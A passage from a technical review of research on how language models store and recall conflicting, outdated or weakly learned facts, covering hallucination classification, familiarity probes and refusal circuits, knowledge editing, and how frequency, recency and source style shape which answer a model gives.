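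Reminding models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of their other errors. Part of that gap comes from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. They selected questions for the first group because a different prompt had produced the right answer, and for the second because six attempts had failed.

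The design also leaves out most stored conflicts. Simhi and colleagues set aside every question that drew a mixture of right and wrong answers, about 5% of the total. A model split evenly between A and B would give both answers over six attempts about 97% of the time.

### Errors that rewording can correct

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) started with a wrong answer and checked whether any rewording corrected it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. For each question, they combined 30 paraphrases with several instructions and five ways of choosing words from the model's probabilities. They call an error recoverable if any combination produces the right answer, and persistent if every combination produces a confident wrong answer. They put a question in a separate class if the model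 is never right but admits uncertainty at least once.

They call recoverable errors "semantic illusions" and persistent ones "confabulations". This use of "confabulation" is broader than usual, since it would cover a former coach whom the model names every time as well as an invented one.

One instruction had a large effect on the shares, which Kim and colleagues report for ten paraphrases:

| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Uncertainty expressed |
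|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the persistent errors, in other words, were confident only because the prompts had asked for nothing but an answer.

Kim and colleagues then tested existing methods for detecting and correcting errors, giving them only the original question. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of recoverable errors but only 2–4% of persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors. These differences are better evidence for the distinction than the effect of Simhi and colleagues' reminder, because many of these methods do not reword anything. Detection rates differed less between the two kinds of error. Without the "I don't know" instruction, the uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of persistent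 errors and 36% of recoverable ones. With it, they missed 50% of the few persistent errors that remained, although results varied widely between detectors.

Neither division of errors matches the three states. The table shows how each method would probably classify the four models asked about the coach.

| What the model read | KScope | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, after a wrong answer |
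|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the team | Absent | Lacks the answer | Persistent or uncertain, barring a lucky guess |
| One passing mention of B | Absent or consistent correct, depending on the options | Lacks the answer, or set aside | Recoverable |
| Many pages naming A, many naming B | Conflicting correct, if A is an option | Set aside | Recoverable |
| Many pages naming A, none naming B | Consistent wrong, if A is an option | Lacks the answer | Persistent |

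Only KScope has a category for conflict. Kim and colleagues' test would not separate weak knowledge from stored conflict, and both schemes for classifying errors would often group the outdated answer with ignorance.

### Is weak knowledge rare?

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, report that models are "rarely uncertain". They asked eight models ten times about each of roughly 6,500 facts from Wikidata, programming and mathematics. The models were Llama-3.2 with 1, 3 and 11 billion parameters, Qwen-3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. They defined a model's confidence in a fact as the share of its ten answers that were right, and counted the fact as known if the right answer was the most frequent. Confidence was sharply concentrated at 1 for known facts and skewed towards 0 for unknown ones.

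But a score near 0 does not mean the model was unsure. A model that named the outdated coach A ten times would score 0, as would one that named ten different wrong coaches. The Wikidata set, which contained the most unknown facts, dated from September 2025, later than every model's knowledge cutoff. Feng and colleagues also interpret the low scores as awareness of not knowing, but their prompts for Wikidata and programming told the models to guess and always give an answer.

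The sampling settings would also hide some weak preferences. Feng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable words even more probable, and a "top-p" of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable words that together reach 70%. If a model gave the wrong answer A 70% and the right answer B 30%, A would reach the limit alone, so the model would choose A in all ten attempts and B would score 0. KScope avoids this distortion by using a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

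Other evidence suggests that the settings are only part of the explanation. Simhi and colleagues found few mixed results without a top-p limit. They also tried temperatures up to 1.5 and changed other settings one at a time, and on average 92–94% of their labels agreed between any two versions. Changing the wording has a larger effect. In Kim and colleagues' tests, most wrong answers were recoverable, but the right answer to a typical recoverable question appeared for only 13% of the paraphrases with Llama and 17% with Gemma. Simhi and colleagues had tested the same Llama model, also on TriviaQA, but mostly by repeating one prompt. Weak knowledge is therefore probably more common than the clustering near 0 and 1 suggests, though some of these low success rates could reflect well-learned facts that most wordings fail to bring out.

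### How many failures would prove absence?

*FAITH* (2026), a method for making models more truthful, treats six wrong answers out of six as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. This assumes that a model with the knowledge would be right half the time, and so would fail six times in a row only 1.6% of the time. But a model that gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 12% would fail six times in a row 46% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures in a row are good evidence only against success rates above about 3/*n*. A hundred failures would still leave open any rate up to 3%, and a model with no knowledge of the team might guess B 2% of the time.

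One correct answer is not conclusive either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) argues that a right answer to any paraphrase is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model answering freely has so many possible answers. That is convincing for an obscure name, but less so when a question has few plausible answers. If a model that is purely guessing has a 2% chance of naming B on each attempt, it has a 45% chance of naming B at least once in 30 independent attempts. The paper also cautions that one right answer does not make a model reliable.

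Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one, but never the reverse. They therefore treat the share of persistent errors as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompts cannot reach. Their labels after 10 paraphrases agreed well with those after 30, so further paraphrases of the same kind would change little. A different kind of prompt might still succeed, and hidden states may contain an answer that no prompt has drawn out.

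In Xia and colleagues' word-naming tests of six models in English and Chinese, agreement among 20 samples predicted whether a model's most probable answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. Agreement separated missing words that the model could recognise from those it could not less well, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.66.

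## Do hidden states show that a model does not know or is unsure?

Two models may name the same wrong coach with the same confidence, one because it has never read about the team and the other because it has learned something false. Their hidden states might still differ, since the team's name would be new to only one of them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B.

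Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

The vectors *d* are fixed directions, *b* is a constant, and each *a* is the strength of one direction in the current hidden state. For any one token, almost all the strengths are zero, and none can be negative. Researchers call each direction a feature and infer what it represents from the text that activates it.

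Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest. They searched for features that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown names across all four types and came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Wilson Brown", an invented player. The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 real songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, so they don't only detect invented names.

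These features can control refusals. Adding the unknown-name direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Changing the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction made it decline far fewer of them. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they changed, so the signal may have less influence at its natural strength.

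The features also affect recall. Attention heads are the parts of a model that copy information from one word position to another, and some carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name weakened their attention to that name.

### Refusal as the default

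In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, refusal seems to be the starting point, and familiarity switches it off. The company's researchers traced how features activate and suppress one another when the model answers a question such as "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" They found roughly this sequence:

1. The question-and-answer format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
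2. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthen them.
3. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With refusal suppressed, the link between Jordan and basketball decides the answer.

The third step didn't happen for "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, and Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

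The same circuit can explain some made-up answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing these "known" features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku evidently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall a paper by him, and once it had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

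This account is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to measure the gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it. The names were 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented ones for each of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The study measured how concentrated a model's internal activity was at the end of the question. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 and from obscure real ones with 0.96 to 1.00, and the separation was almost perfect even in the smallest model.

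The smallest model's factual accuracy was much worse. It got all five answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. This grading could count an answer as wrong for being cut short, but the smallest model still did worst under more lenient grading, with 6 athletes compared with 16, 24 and 33. The models also made almost no use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once.

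### Errors that look like recall

If a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked about, a detector based on familiarity should miss errors about familiar names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave each model 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama completed 3,506 correctly.

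To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on what the model associated with that name. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" would be an associated error, because the two names often appear together. Saying that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland could be an unassociated error, since the model may just be picking a likely city. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

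In Llama, associated errors resembled correct answers at every stage that Cheang and colleagues examined. The hidden states for the person's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors were about 5% smaller in the middle layers. Attention then carried as much information from the name to the end of the prompt for associated errors as for correct answers. By layer 25, the hidden states at the end of prompts about different people had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) For unassociated errors it was about 0.5, probably because those hidden states still mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

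Detectors had the trouble this would predict. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from each type of error.

| What the detector used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
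| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Repeated questioning was also worse at detecting associated errors than unassociated ones. In both models, agreement among five sampled answers gave an AUROC of about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

The last row of the table shows that page views, which contain no information about the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as Llama's hidden states did. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%. A probe that seems to detect ignorance may therefore mostly be detecting obscurity. Obscurity is a good guide to ignorance in general, but a probe that relies on it could miss cases where the model doesn't know an unusual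 fact about a celebrity.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to decline questions. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers, Llama declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type but only 28% of the associated type. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type to only 33%.

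Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers defined these errors by their reliance on the name. But they found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which they had not used to sort the errors. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so some "unassociated" errors rely on the name as much as those correct answers do.

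The conclusion seems sound for these two models and four kinds of fact, provided it keeps the word "mainly". An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but better than chance, so the last hidden state holds some information that separates the associated errors from correct answers. The study doesn't examine outdated answers separately, but if thousands of pages connect a coach with a team, a model should recall that connection as strongly after the coach leaves as before.

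### Reading uncertainty from the question

Weak knowledge is harder to study than ignorance, which researchers can ensure by asking about an invented name. They usually take some measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of repeated answers, and test whether hidden states predict it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) samples answers to many questions, labels each question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trains a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. The probe works even on the last token of the question, before the model starts answering. The tests include Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B.

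This greatly reduces the compute needed to estimate uncertainty, but the probe has the same limitation as its labels, because high entropy can come from either ignorance or a stored conflict.

Researchers can also train a probe to predict, before a model answers, whether the answer will be right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A direction learned from general trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and was a better predictor than the models' stated confidence. The probe's score correlated strongly with whether models replied "I don't know". These results make it unlikely that the probe learned only quirks of one dataset, though it could still have learned which subjects are obscure.

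Ferrando and colleagues found a feature of this kind in Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B. They looked only at questions the model had answered, and the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature may therefore represent the general idea of something being unknown, which the model also uses when it lacks an answer itself.

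The Internal Confidence method of Chen and colleagues needs no training. It prompts a model to say whether it can answer a question, then takes a weighted average of the probability of "yes" across layers and tokens. The weights are proportional to e^(−distance²), with distance measured from the last layer and the last token, so about 97% of the total weight falls on the last two layers at the last two tokens. The table shows the average AUROC over two sets of factual questions and one of school mathematics.

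| Model | "Yes" at the last layer and token only | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

On mathematics questions with Qwen, it took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 152 seconds for semantic entropy, and had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.60). This makes it useful for deciding when to look something up, although an average AUROC of 0.67 means it is often wrong.

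Early signals can also depend on how researchers label the answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests versions of Ouro, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning to predict whether its eventual answer would be correct. The test included only cases where Ouro had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, but it fell to 0.523, close to chance, when the label was based on the first final answer in each response.

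### True, false or neither

The probes described so far score every question on a single scale from likely wrong to likely right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that such a scale cannot represent statements that a model has no grounds to accept or reject. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and a third class about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled this third class "neither" because no model could have learned anything about places like Staakess.

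Their method trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class from the other two, and converts the three scores into probabilities. It uses the hidden states of every token rather than just the last, because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia". It then uses held-out examples to turn the probabilities into a set of labels that should include the correct one at a chosen rate. A set with two labels, or none, indicates that the classification is uncertain.

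The study covered 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary true-or-false probes often labelled statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence, even when they could abstain. The three-way probe did much better and also transferred better between subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. They scored 1.93 on a measure of how many dimensions the two directions occupy, where exact opposites would score 1 and directions at right angles would score 2.

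This is good evidence that a lack of support for a statement looks different from support for its opposite, at least when the names are invented. It is weaker evidence for a signal of ignorance, because every "neither" statement contains unfamiliar names and the probe may be detecting those. A better test would use facts the model never learned about well-known cities. The "neither" direction also lacks causal evidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed hidden states along the "true" direction, which raised the probability of correct words more than that of random ones, but they did not do the same with the "neither" direction.

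The scheme has no label for "both", the fourth value in Belnap's logic. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label a statement "neither" when neither it nor its negation has enough support. A model with conflicting information about who coaches a team might give coach A a probability of 0.45 and everyone else a combined 0.55. If the thresholds were 0.7, "A coaches this team" would be labeled "neither", just as it would for a model that had no information about the team.

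### Right answers that never appear

Some knowledge may be too weak to affect what a model says. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. If hidden states give a better ranking than any score based on output probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

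They used about 1,700 questions on who married a person, wrote a book, made a product or released a recording. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then trained a linear probe to judge a question and a proposed answer together. The training questions shared no people or products with the test questions.

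One of the example questions they gave Gemma is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
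| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Output probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. One of the correct answers, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The probe scored it above every wrong answer but still below 0.5, so the probe was better at comparing answers than at recognising a correct one on its own.

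The probe's ranking score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on output probabilities across the three models. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B, so the effect isn't limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. But on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The model's hidden states seem to favour the right answer in those cases, so a model may have weak knowledge of an answer even if it fails 1,000 times in a row. Some of the 9% may be luck, or the probe may give higher scores to answers that look unlike the model's own wrong guesses. To estimate how much of the effect to discount, one could add a wrong name that the model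 had also never produced and count how often the probe ranked it first.

Differences between the tests may explain why Cheang and colleagues found that probes could barely separate correct answers from associated errors in similar models. They compared answers to different questions, using hidden states from the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues compared candidate answers to the same question, so differences in how famous the subjects were could not affect the ranking. Their probe could also use the model's hidden state after it had read each answer. A model may hold information that helps it check a proposed answer without using that information to produce one.

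### One familiarity scale or a separate signal for ignorance?

Ferrando and colleagues found one feature for known names and another for unknown ones, but both could reflect a single signal. Their autoencoders do not allow negative feature strengths, so even if familiarity were a single scale from unknown to famous names, an autoencoder would need two features, one for each end, to represent it. The researchers also dropped names about which a model got only one fact right, which removed many of the cases that could have shown whether there was a gradual change between the ends.

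*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, sorted into ten levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented names. It trains a probe to separate the popular names from the invented ones, then uses it to score those in between. In Bielik-11B, the probe's scores rose with popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The model's share of correct answers also rose, from 6% at the lowest level to 68% at the highest.

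The correlation was weaker in other models, at only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B. Further training on Polish text seems to make the difference. It raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in one based on Mistral-NeMo-12B. This supports the idea that the scores reflect how much a model has read about something. It does not explain why obscure writers scored nearly the same as national stars in Gemma and Qwen, while both groups scored higher than invented names. Perhaps in those models the probe learned to recognise something artificial about the invented names.

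The results of steering are also consistent with a single scale. In Gemma-4-12B, moving hidden states in one direction raised the refusal rate for famous entities from 24% to 100%, and moving them in the opposite direction lowered the rate for unfamiliar ones from 73% to 0%. But among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity score was little better than chance at predicting which ones the model would decline to discuss. Hidden states in later layers predicted this well, so the decision to refuse depends on more than familiarity.

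The evidence suggests that hidden states represent how familiar a name is, with ignorance at the low end of the scale. Haiku declines to answer by default, and recognising a name removes that default. The errors that detectors catch in Llama and Mistral are mostly about obscure people. The probes of Gekhman and colleagues show that hidden states also carry weaker information about the particular answer. None of these experiments isolates a signal that the model has no answer to a question, independent of how familiar the question's subject is.

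Researchers could test for one by training a model on text about invented people, because they would control how often each person appears and how often the text gives a particular fact, such as a birthplace. Some people would appear often but without a birthplace, while others would appear rarely but always with one. Pham and colleagues already use invented biographies to create conflicts.

| Mentions of the person | Mentions of the birthplace | If there is only a familiarity scale | If there is a separate ignorance signal |
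|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | Looks known | Signal off |
| 1,000 | 0 | Looks known | Signal on |
| 20 | 20 | Looks mostly unfamiliar | Signal off, or weak |
| 0 | 0 | Looks unfamiliar | Signal on |

The second and third rows would settle this. If a probe for missing birthplaces has found a signal separate from familiarity, it should still work at levels of familiarity it wasn't trained on. Steering along the probe's direction should then change whether the model declines to name a birthplace, without changing its answers to other questions about the same person. Adding people whose birthplaces are mentioned one, five and ten times would also show whether weak knowledge lies on the same line as ignorance or the signal switches off abruptly once the model has learned something.

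The experiment would be most informative in a large model. Researchers have predicted correctness and semantic entropy from the hidden states of models with 70 billion parameters, but neither measure separates a missing fact from an unfamiliar subject. Brzezinka's 2026 tests of familiarity used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

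## How do contradictory facts get into a model, and where do they compete?

Most web pages name whoever coached the team when the page was written, and nobody goes back to correct the old ones. Training gives a model a reason to keep every name it meets. Suppose a share *q* of the pages about a team names A and the rest name B, the pages arrive in random order, and nothing else in them shows which name to expect. If the model currently gives A a probability of *p*, a page naming A pushes A's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a page naming B pushes it down in proportion to *p*. The average push is

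*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*

The push disappears only when *p* equals *q*. If 60 pages name A for every 40 that name B, the model settles at 60:40, because dropping B would make it worse at predicting 40% of the pages.

Pham and colleagues found something close to this in four small models: GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each on invented biographies that gave 1,000 people two incompatible universities or employers, both equally often. The average probabilities of the two answers were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, and at least as close in the other models. Each answer was among the two most probable in 74–89% of the runs, which suggests that the models weren't simply sure of one answer for half the people and of the other for the rest. Across five wordings of the prompt, each answer came first at least once for 49% of the people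 in GPT-2 XL and for 65–69% in the other models.

### Old answers under new ones

The calculation changes if the model learns A thoroughly and then reads only pages naming B. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats factual recall as a simple memory, a matrix of weights that pairs a vector for each subject (its key, *k*) with a vector for the answer (*u*). One training step on a new fact changes the matrix by roughly

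Δ*W* = *η*(*u* − *ū*)*k*ᵀ

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The change spills over to other subjects in proportion to how far their keys overlap with *k*. The paper uses this to explain why new facts damage stored facts about similar subjects. A new answer about the same subject is the extreme case, since the overlap is complete. If the model is sure of A, *ū* is close to A's vector, so each step adds some of B and subtracts some of A.

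Training doesn't fully replace A with B, because the steps shrink as B's probability approaches 1. Suppose A's score starts at 10, and the scores of B and a few other names start at 0. By the time B has risen to 7.5 and A has fallen to 2.5, B's probability is about 99% and training has almost stopped. A is still about twelve times as probable as any name other than B.

Experiments also suggest that old answers often remain in a model after it is edited to give new ones. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied ROME and MEMIT, which change a fact by rewriting weights in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. An edit might make a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. For each method in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers found a fixed set of positions in the edited weights that undid many different edits when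 set to zero. Each set covered 4.5–15% of the weights in the edited layer. Zeroing these positions made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68–82% of edited facts not used in the search. A single set of positions could hardly contain hundreds of unrelated answers, so the original answers must still have been elsewhere in the model.

These edits are more abrupt than ordinary training, but fine-tuning can hide facts too. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model that had just started learning new facts could recall only 17% of its old ones. Training had shifted the hidden states for all the old facts in a common direction, and removing the part of the weight change that caused this shift restored accuracy to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same repair raised accuracy from 55% to only 91%, so some of the old facts had actually been lost by then.

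The old answer also occasionally resurfaces without any intervention. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after a common kind of fine-tuning had changed a fact in Qwen3-4B, the model still gave the old answer to 4–10% of reworded questions, depending on the dataset.

### Frequency

If training only matched frequencies, the truth would have no advantage over an equally common mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would assign each solution a probability of 50%.

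A model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution on 59% of problems when the errors in its training text were random, but on only about 49% when one false rule produced all the errors of a given type. Results were similar in models with up to 3 billion parameters, which favoured the correct solution on 55–57% of problems with random errors and 50% with a consistent false rule. When the errors were consistent, frequency mattered more than truth. The model favoured the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the text followed the false rule, and on 90% of problems when 80% of the text did.

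The name of a team's former coach resembles the consistent error because every old page repeats it. If anything, the comparison probably understates the problem for factual knowledge, since a model can in principle work out a sum but can't calculate who coaches a team.

Krestnikov also shows that comparing the correct answer with a single rival, a common way of measuring such preferences, is misleading. Suppose half the pages name the current coach, B, and the other half are divided equally among five former coaches. A model that copied these frequencies would give B 50% and each of the others 10%. B would be five times as likely as any single rival, although the model had no preference for current information. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share rose from 59% to 78% when Krestnikov compared it only with the one error in the training text, instead of every error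 the generator could have produced.

A model's answer is harder to change once the model has learned the fact from a large body of text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the text gave a false version (a tiger instead of a cheetah).

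| Share of the text giving the false version | Share of answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

At 50%, the true version stayed ahead, presumably because the models had already been trained on it so often. For individual facts, the leading version tended to switch suddenly after long periods without change.

Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces a belief and does not make the model less certain, because the share of "ambiguous" answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout. But they counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither version of the fact. A model split evenly between cheetah and tiger would name one of them every time, so this measure would miss a stored conflict.

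### Recency

When training text is in chronological order, the newest version of a fact has a large advantage. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters on records of at least 25,000 invented people, with 1,000 records per person covering 2000 to 2024. Employers changed often, universities less often, and birthdays never. Some models were trained on each person's records in chronological order, and others on the same records shuffled.

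In the versions with dated records, the chronological model answered well about the years it had just trained on and poorly about earlier ones, while the shuffled model could answer about all the years. Zhao and Zhu attribute the difference to how much the date helps with prediction. Knowing the year *Y* can reduce the loss by at most the conditional mutual information MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*), which is how much the year reveals about the value *V* once the person and attribute *I* are known. In chronological order, neighbouring records nearly always agree, so over any short stretch this quantity is close to zero and the model can ignore the date. In shuffled order, a record from 2005 may come just before one from 2020, and the model needs the date to tell the two employers apart.

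A model trained on dated text in shuffled order can learn that someone worked at one company in 2005 and another in 2020. These facts are compatible, so the shuffling doesn't have to produce a stored conflict. Problems arise when the pages or the questions leave out the date.

Shuffled training also made facts harder to replace. The chronological models needed 27–58% fewer training steps before a new value overtook the old one. Zhao and Zhu then briefly trained Gemma-2-9B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on a mix of shuffled older records and recent ones in chronological order. This raised its accuracy on undated questions about current facts from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must have come from training on the records at all, but the model also needed fewer steps to learn later changes than a copy trained on the same records fully shuffled.

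Ordinary pretraining is closer to the shuffled case. Developers also usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so later pages change the weights less, which further weakens any advantage of appearing late. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model, and measured how much better the model then predicted their text. A copy's position within the first 90% of the run hardly affected the final result. But early copies kept only 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for late ones, so early copies must have had a much stronger effect at first, most of which later training removed. The study concerns the wording of documents rather than competing facts, and the point at which a document appeared also determined what other text surrounded it. Still, it gives little reason to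 expect that the last page about a team in the training data will determine which coach the model names.

### Style and source

Models also learn more from some kinds of text than from others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies differed in style, and each had five wordings. The researchers then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from a particular style, so 50% meant no preference.

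| Comparison | Facts from the first style favoured |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

Facts from newspapers still won 64.8% of the time against facts from novels when the test sentences read like a novel, so the preference did not come from matching style. It varied between models and grew with size within the Pythia family. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time.

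Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they began some biographies with the name of an invented newspaper, and made other biographies support one group of newspapers more often than another. When both groups had equal support, Llama showed almost no preference on new conflicts between them. When one had more support, Llama favoured that group's claims, even about people mentioned in no other biography. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier studies with a similar result, in which models learned more from sources that their other training data supported.

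A model can learn a claim from text that it would rate as suspect if asked. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many of the documents used to implant claims as highly likely to be machine-written, yet training on them changed its answers to match those claims.

None of these preferences would reliably lead a model to the current coach, because an old newspaper report is as formal as a new one and agreed with other reports from the time.

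### A trace of training order

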